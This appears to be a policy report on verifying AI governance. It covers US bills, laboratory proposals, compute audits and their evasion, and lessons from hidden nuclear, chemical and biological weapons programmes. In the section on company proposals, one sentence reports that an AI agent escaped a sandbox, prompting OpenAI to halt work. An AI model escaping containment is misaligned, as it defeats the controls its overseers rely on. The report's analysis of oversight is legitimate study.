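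There is no comparable federal law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on frontier AI by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

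The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July set duties that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but this would not by itself cover a model kept for internal use. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would come closer to covering such models because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

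Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Limits that company leaders propose

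On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity as a shared measure of progress and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

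OpenAI addresses its proposal for limits on AI to frontier laboratories. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since OpenAI reports that it halted work on its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that the halt hurt its competitive position. But the company itself chose to pause, and outsiders know of the pause from the company's own account.

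A limit that moves with demonstrated safeguards would cope better with technical progress than a fixed number of FLOP. But it would require developers to supply evidence about their safeguards as well as their models, and a hidden laboratory would supply none. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules partly so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind, but those laboratories would still risk falling behind a hidden competitor.

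On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rival outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. According to Stanton, a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. A developer therefore could not avoid the rules by keeping a model off the market.

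Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They could help check whether a company's declarations are complete as well as correct, because someone who attends meetings and sees budgets and job queues may notice an undeclared project. This would work only at companies the government had already identified as frontier developers, and the evaluators might still miss a project that managers confined to a small group.

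Amodei argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because a single defecting company could put the public at risk. For developers in China, who are beyond the reach of American law, he would rely on export controls, a block on remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights and trade secrets. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to help improve later ones. It also delayed training its next model from November to January, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

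One reason to wait for the legal text before judging Amodei's principles is the draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases harder to stop. However, Amodei later called for a power to block models, which suggests he supports stronger rules than those in the draft.

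| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers the duty | Who checks | Programmes outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Providers, to the Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The Commission | Purely military systems; models never on the EU market; research before release (disputed) |
| SB 53 (California law) | Developers, to the public and the state | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for large companies | State authorities | Smaller training runs; federal government programmes |
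| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal teams and auditors, to the company's board | Work on a "frontier" model | An auditor the company hires | Non-signers; government programmes |
| Paris Call (voluntary) | Signers, through shared alerts | Serious incidents | Outside testers "where appropriate" | The US, China, Google, Meta and other non-signers |
| Three US bills (not law) | Developers, to a new federal regulator | Varies by bill; release, for a MONITOR licence | The regulator; also resident evaluators under SAFE | Developers beyond US jurisdiction |
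| Altman and Brockman (proposal) | Frontier laboratories, to an unspecified body | Successive capability limits, with no first figure | Unspecified | Laboratories that do not agree; governments |
| Amodei (proposal) | Frontier companies, to evaluators or regulators | Start of training or internal use | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Foreign developers, except through export controls |

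### Auditing the computing a company lists

To know what a company is doing, an auditor needs an account of how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a method for producing and checking one. They want companies to slow AI progress by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable, and the audit has to confirm that companies have done so. In their illustration, this research takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one.

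For every workload, the company first logs the chip-hours, chip type, time and person responsible. For a research job, it also logs the code and data. For a job that answers users' questions, it records the model, the amount of text and usually the transcript. Links between jobs would let an auditor trace an experiment back to the AI agent that launched it.

Next, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the workloads. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research even if it also improves safety. The company separately estimates how much of its computing is idle. It then publishes each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

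The company would choose those projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it uses, so a large mislabelled project would be hard to hide. A project that used 10% of the category's computing would have about a 96% chance of being chosen at least once in 30 independent draws, compared with about 26% for one that used 1%.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy adversarial pressure. If that means 6% of the company's computing, a company with a million H100-equivalents could still misreport 60,000 of them. At 40% of rated speed, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks. Such an audit could therefore confirm a large change in how a company uses its chips without ruling out a large secret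 run.

The log also has to be complete for any of this to work. Dean and Larsen want it to cover all the computing a company uses, but the company itself draws up the list of what it uses. Two of the attacks that worry them most are using computing outside the company and misclassifying research, partly because neither requires an outright lie.

Suppose a company lists a million H100-equivalents in its log and correctly reports that 20% of them do capabilities research. It also uses 300,000 at a partner's site, all for capabilities research, and leaves them out of the log. The true share is 500,000 out of 1.3 million, or 38%. An auditor who checked every line of the log would still get 20%.

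Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not doing this, in a document that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious liability. Executives could still lie, and employees could run a project without their leaders' knowledge. But a chief executive and board who faced liability would probably investigate before signing. An operator that publishes no disclosures would not face that pressure.

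### Military and classified programmes

Military and national security work is the broadest category exempt by law. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for those purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Systems that also have civilian uses remain covered, which limits the gap as long as the leading models are commercial products. But a defence ministry that trained a model for its own use would not have to notify the Commission, however large the training run.

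Other international agreements have similar exclusions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence, and the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, also from 2024, covers only non-military AI. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) criticises the White House Accord for not regulating autonomous weapons.

Governments' discussions of military AI are mostly about how armed forces use it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reviews the talks on autonomous weapons, which a group of government experts has led since 2017 under a convention on conventional weapons. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument, while others considered existing law sufficient. The experts were still debating which weapons to include and what human control the law requires.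 A treaty that settled those questions would still not require a ministry to declare a training run.

One reason for the exemption, cited in the AI Act's explanatory text, is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The text also describes international law as the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force, which is close to an argument some states make against a new weapons treaty. It refers to the operational needs of national security work as well. A rival could use the declared date and size of a training run to judge what to expect, and an inspector who read the logs might learn what the model was for.

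The argument from existing law is weak for training. The laws of war govern how armed forces fight and set no limit on the models a state may train in peacetime. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful, but each state carries out its own reviews and need not publish them.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion makes sense in a law that mainly regulates products on a market, but in an arms control agreement it would leave out the programmes that rivals fear most. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was useful because it applied to weapons tests. Under a military exemption, a government could also lawfully avoid declaring a training run by moving it from a commercial data centre to a defence site, and its declarations would still be correct and complete.

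Secrecy is the more serious objection, and nuclear inspection offers a partial answer. Under the standard IAEA agreement, a state without nuclear weapons may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The state must agree on the arrangements with the agency and keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. The agency does not approve the military activity or learn classified details about it.

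An AI agreement could similarly let a ministry declare how many chips it was keeping out of inspection without explaining their purpose. This would reassure other members only if the exempt cluster were small. At 40% of rated speed, 50,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, more than the estimate for training Grok 4. To keep a year's computation below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the ministry could exempt only about 800 of them.

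## Programmes hidden from past arms control agreements

Iraq, the Soviet Union, Syria, North Korea and Iran all belonged to agreements that banned weapons programmes or required members to report the materials for them. All five hid work that those agreements covered, sometimes in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Because the five had joined the agreements, other members had legal grounds to object once they discovered the work, but in most cases the discovery took years.

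### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in 1972. The agreement followed the agency's standard text, INFCIRC/153, and obliged Iraq to report all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handled it.

Inspection under INFCIRC/153 resembles a stock audit. The basic method is nuclear material accountancy, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as independent measurement backed by containment and surveillance, meaning seals and cameras. The operator records each batch that enters or leaves a plant. At the end of a period, usually a year, inspectors work out how much material is unaccounted for (MUF):

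MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.6 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.4 kg, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain it. They compare such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

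The agency also graded its own inspections against two goals, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2017). The quantity goal was to detect the loss of a significant quantity over the year, and the timeliness goal was to detect a sudden diversion soon enough. Both goals concerned material already in the accounts. If a state feeds a secret plant with uranium it never reported, none of the four terms in the equation changes, and the MUF at its declared plants can be zero.

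After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, Iraq ran a secret programme for about nine years to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons, which the United States had used in the Second World War. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs about 90%. A calutron sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends their paths into arcs. The heavier isotope, uranium-238, follows an arc about 0.6% wider, so the two isotopes land in slightly different places. The method is slow and uses a great deal of electricity. Western analysts considered it obsolete and were not looking for it.

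Iraq developed the calutrons at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre where IAEA inspectors checked research reactor fuel about twice a year. Routine inspections covered agreed points in declared facilities, and the inspectors did not enter the neighbouring buildings. The agency could have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had no evidence about where to look and had never used this power to search for an undeclared site. Iraq was also building a full-sized enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad.

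American intelligence did little better. At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites, but UN inspectors eventually identified more than twenty. Aircraft bombed Tarmiya without anyone recognising that it was a nuclear site.

The programme came to light because Iraq lost the war. The ceasefire terms gave inspectors far wider powers than INFCIRC/153, but Iraq's first declaration still left out the enrichment work. An Iraqi engineer who had reached American forces then told them about the calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors tried to enter a military base near Fallujah and photographed trucks carrying calutron parts out of the back, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the programme in July. When inspectors seized documents on bomb design in September, Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

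Iraq had also planned to misuse its declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and build one bomb before inspectors could report the diversion. The details became known in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and Iraq handed over a large collection of documents. Accurate records of the fuel would have given little protection if Iraq had completed the work between inspections.

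Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and UN sanctions continued until 2003. By then Iraq had no active programme, but it could not persuade Washington of this, partly because it had hidden the earlier one so successfully. The United States and its allies invaded that year, and their search teams found no revived programme.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA first tightened rules it could change under existing agreements. Originally, a state only had to provide the design of a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully spend years building an enrichment plant without telling anyone. Modified Code 3.1, adopted in 1992, requires the state to start providing design information when it decides to build.

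Other changes needed new consent from each state. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which widened what a state declares and where inspectors can go. A state under the protocol also reports its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing even when it involves no nuclear material, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit anywhere on the site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also ask to visit other places to resolve a question about the declarations.

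The protocol also gives inspectors broad rights to take environmental samples. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the dust for uranium or plutonium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The isotopes in one particle can show that somebody handled highly enriched uranium, even if they have since removed the machines and cleaned the building. The isotopes show much less about how much uranium there was or where it came from. When inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and later tests largely supported that explanation.

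The protocol would probably have exposed Iraq's work at Tuwaitha, because inspectors could have sampled the neighbouring buildings. It would have been less likely to expose the work at Tarmiya, because Iraq would not have declared the site and the agency would have needed some reason to ask about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly distinguishes accounting for everything that known data centres do from ruling out hidden ones.

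The agency's board cannot impose the protocol, which binds only states that accept it. At the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements did not have it in force. North Korea never accepted it, nor did Syria under Bashar al-Assad. Iran signed it but never ratified it. Inspectors have learned most from the protocol about the states that worried them least, because a state with something to hide has an obvious reason to refuse it.

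Changes in technology have also made hidden programmes harder for inspectors to find. A centrifuge plant able to make enough material for one bomb a year can fit in a warehouse and use less power than many factories. The calutrons that Iraq hid needed far more space and power.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three sponsors. It bans members from developing, making or keeping biological agents in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The limit depends on what the agents are for, and the treaty provides no inspectors to check this. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

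The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 that officially made medicines and vaccines. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Real civilian research provided cover for the weapons work, because fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Some of the scientists later said they had believed that the United States was secretly doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

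The first public clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and accused the Soviet Union the following year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several leading American scientists found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team of American and Russian researchers mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

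Western governments learned the scale of the programme in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly to avoid weakening him, and sent teams to four sites in January 1991. Their hosts concealed much of the equipment and denied the programme's purpose. A second senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992. That year, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop.

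The Soviet Union and Russia faced almost no penalty for their secret biological weapons programme. Russia agreed to allow visits, but these lapsed in the mid-1990s, and it never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest companies. AI developers could make the same argument against inspections of their training code.

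### Syria's reactor and its chemical weapons

Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1992 and was required to give the IAEA the design of any reactor it decided to build. Around 2001 it began building one in the eastern desert, in Deir el-Zour province, and did not declare it. American officials later said that North Korea had helped and that the building closely resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon. Syria disguised the building with extra walls and a false roof, and omitted the usual signs of a reactor, such as a cooling tower and heavy perimeter defences.

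Syria's reactor stayed secret for about six years. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of the interior, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building in September 2007. In April 2008, seven months after the attack, the IAEA learned what the United States knew about the site. By then Syria had removed the wreckage and put up a new building. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found man-made uranium particles. Syria then refused to let them return.

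In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. Inspectors could finish their work only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In August 2026 the new authorities took them to Deir el-Zour and to a second site at an undisclosed location (Hürriyet Daily News, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). The board closed the case unanimously on 9 September, almost two decades after the bombing. Delegates applauded (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past*). The resolution recorded that Syria had remedied the breach and that its previously undeclared nuclear material was now under agency safeguards (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, Esed rejimi döneminden kalan Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*).

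Syria did declare much of its chemical weapons programme. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, and under threat of American air strikes, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation removed and destroyed them.

Syria's declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention was incomplete. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the convention, sent a special team from 2014 to check the declaration against samples, interviews and records. The team found traces of nerve agents in places where Syria had declared none. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration without resolving the main discrepancies. International investigators also held the government responsible for a sarin attack on the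 town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In 2021, members of the convention suspended Syria's voting rights.

Syria declared 26 chemical weapons sites, but after Assad fell, the OPCW said that more than 100 might have been involved in the programme. OPCW inspectors had known for a decade that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not establish what was missing without the government's help. Destroying the 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons that Syria did declare still left it with much less to use.

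### North Korea's disputed declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first declaration, it reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors tested this with radioactive decay. Plutonium contains some of the isotope plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows the plutonium's age. If *t* is the number of years since separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

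*R* = *e*^(0.0485*t*) − 1

Plutonium separated one year earlier has a ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of about 0.05, and plutonium separated three years earlier has a ratio of about 0.16. Samples from one separation operation should all give the same age. The samples from North Korea gave several ages, which suggested that it had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The IAEA found this gap in North Korea's declaration within months of receiving it.

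The measurements could not show how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence thought it might be enough for one or two bombs. Two waste sites near Yongbyon probably held evidence, and satellite pictures showed North Korea disguising one of them. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and the next month announced that it would leave the treaty.

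North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and the promise of new power reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but the agreement postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already produced. In the late 1990s North Korea began secretly pursuing a second route to a bomb, uranium enrichment. American intelligence agencies took several years to piece this together, and US officials confronted North Korea in October 2002.

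North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, so North Korea could leave instead of continuing to hide its programme once inspection became too uncomfortable. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. They had not known about the plant, although it was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched sites in the world.

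Suspicions of hidden programmes were sometimes wrong. In 1998 American officials believed that a large tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri held a secret reactor or reprocessing plant. North Korea allowed a visit in 1999 in connection with food aid, and the Americans found the tunnels empty and unsuitable for either facility.

### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since May 1974. In 1985 it began a secret centrifuge programme, and it later enriched small amounts of uranium that it had not reported. An exile opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, possibly with information from a foreign intelligence service. Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare Natanz because no uranium had arrived there. That was a fair reading of the old 180-day rule, but Iran's earlier enrichment of unreported uranium clearly breached the safeguards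 agreement.

Even after the exposure in 2002, Iran hid another enrichment plant, built under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, apparently after learning that it had been discovered.

Another group of undeclared sites dates from before 2003, when, according to the IAEA and Western governments, Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) recounts that the IAEA investigated this work from 2002 until 2015 and paused while that year's nuclear deal was in effect. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of documents from a Tehran warehouse. From 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. The Arms Control Association's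 *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called the evidence of undeclared work compelling and noted that the agency linked some of the sites to pre-2003 activities. The archive and the particles therefore mostly exposed an old programme.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these sites amounted to non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

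The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants and left inspectors knowing little about its nuclear material. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* points out that shortly before the attacks, the IAEA had confirmed that all of Iran's enrichment activities remained under safeguards. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors would normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the attacks.

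Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025. In September the two agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. It still admitted inspectors to most undamaged sites until February 2026. Newsday reported that they had visited every undamaged site at least once since June 2025, except a power plant under construction. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency has since inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

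IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the board dated 4 June, states that Iran had given no information about the condition of any of its 22 declared nuclear facilities except Bushehr. The agency could not give the current size, composition or location of the enriched uranium stockpile, or the number of centrifuges. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The agency says that until Iran resumes, it cannot give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared material.

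UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025. The Security Council had imposed them in stages from 2006 and lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal. The resolution that lifted them, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, was due to lapse in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption. Until then, any remaining party to the deal could report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August, a few weeks before it expired. Russia and China dispute that the sanctions are valid.

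The board took longer to act on its own finding. The IAEA's statute required it to report the breach to the Security Council, but it put this off at repeated meetings to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western governments. On 9 September 2026, it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran. New penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

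Iran denies any breach. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that its foreign ministry blames the American and Israeli attacks for the lack of access. The attacks explain much of the disruption since June 2025, but not the uranium particles found years earlier. Iran also reasonably worries that inspections could help an attacker choose targets. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused in November to discuss inspections while under threat of attack. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

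By late November the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material. The four Western governments told the board there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has in a sense declared the Isfahan plant, since the IAEA counts it among the 22 facilities, but inspectors cannot check anything about it.

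### What the record of discoveries can support

The table shows the time from the start of each breach to the first solid evidence that reached other governments or inspectors. Where hidden work began before there was a duty to report it, the time is counted from the start of that work. Several starting dates are estimates.

| Hidden programme | Approximate period | Years hidden | First solid evidence | Later confirmation |
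|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: uranium enrichment | 1982–1991 | 9 | Defector, after a war | Inspectors; seized documents |
| Soviet Union: biological weapons | 1975–1989 | 14 | Defector | Russian admission |
| Syria: reactor | 2001–2007 | 6 | Foreign intelligence | Inspectors; a new government |
| Syria: undeclared chemical weapons work | 2013–2014 | 1 | Inspectors | A new government |
| North Korea: plutonium | 1989–1992 | 3 | Inspectors' samples | Satellite pictures (partial) |
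| North Korea: uranium enrichment | late 1990s–2002 | about 5 | Foreign intelligence | North Korea's own display |
| Iran: early enrichment work and Natanz | 1985–2002 | 17 | Exile group | Inspectors |
| Iran: Fordow | about 2006–2009 | 3 | Foreign intelligence | Inspectors |
| Iran: sites from before 2003 | 2003 or earlier–2018 | at least 15 | Documents stolen by foreign intelligence | Inspectors' samples |

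The median is six years. Inspectors supplied the first solid evidence in only two of the nine cases, and both times the state had declared part of the same programme and let them in. Defectors and exiles supplied it in three cases and foreign intelligence in four. Satellite images are not the main source in any row, but governments rarely explain how they learned a secret, and such images may have contributed to several of the intelligence cases.

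Inspectors were much better at confirming a programme once somebody had told them where to look. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to receive and act on tips as well as a way to audit declarations. Three of the six methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for fourteen years before a senior employee defected.

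Late detection is a more serious problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Even the shortest concealment in the table lasted about a year, but most of these states needed years to produce weapons material, so some programmes were discovered before they produced a bomb. Iraq never completed one, and Syria's reactor never operated. By contrast, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months.

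The table leaves out every programme that nobody has found, so it cannot show how often concealment succeeds, and it makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose many programmes start at once and each has a 10% chance of being discovered every year. On average, a programme would stay hidden for ten years. But a table compiled after the first ten years would include only the roughly 65% found by then, which would have stayed hidden for an average of only 4.6 years. The median of six years is therefore more likely to be too short than too long. Nine cases are also too few to estimate the probability of detection reliably, especially since three come from one country.

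Some people draw a more hopeful conclusion from the short list. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons, and fear of discovery may have kept most of them from trying. If so, inspection has succeeded mainly by preventing programmes from starting, and those would not appear in the table either.

A few cases support this. In 2004, while preparing its first declarations under the Additional Protocol, South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. It probably expected inspectors to find out. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003 mainly because of the pressure it faced after its secret nuclear work was exposed. No NPT member is publicly confirmed to have started a secret nuclear weapons programme since Syria began its reactor.

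But most countries had other reasons not to build a bomb. Many had American protection, few had an enemy that a bomb would have deterred, and the cost was high. These reasons also applied before 1991, when inspectors had little chance of finding an undeclared plant, and most countries abstained then too. There may also be newer cases that nobody has found yet. Iran's behaviour after 2002 is mixed evidence, since the same government that halted its weapons work went on to build Fordow in secret.

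Discovery of a hidden programme did not reliably lead to punishment. Russia kept its military laboratories closed, the Security Council did nothing about Syria's reactor, and North Korea built nuclear weapons. A government that had watched these cases could reasonably fear an air strike more than a finding of non-compliance. Panda (2026) argues in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, and expects the same for AI.

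## Finding computing sites that nobody has declared

Uranium dust exposed old nuclear work in Iran, but AI chips leave no such residue, and from the street a building full of them looks much like any other building full of machines. Searchers have to rely on waste heat, electricity use, paperwork and people who talk, and a smaller site gives them less of each.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden chips is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing. Tracking a new chip from the factory, or monitoring one in a declared building, is about as hard whether a dangerous model needs ten thousand chips or one hundred. But an undeclared building is harder to find the smaller it is.

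### What a missed site could do

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If a training run achieves 40% of that, each chip performs 7.9 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. At this rate, 10,000 chips complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 146 days, and 1,000 chips complete 10²⁵ in the same time. Half-precision arithmetic is half as fast, so both runs would take twice as long.

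The table compares these speeds with what an outsider could observe, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how data centres of each size use power and cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling equipment outside | What else looks similar | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Some factories, smelters and cryptocurrency mines | 15 days |
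| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 146 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses | 4 years |

A site in the middle row could exceed the European threshold within five months, and it would look much like a supermarket from the outside.

### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, so people searching for data centres in satellite images look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site a tenth of the size doesn't need towers, and one a hundredth of the size fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

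The evidence for a detection limit of about 10 MW is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer used software to pick out data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection might begin to fail anywhere in that range.

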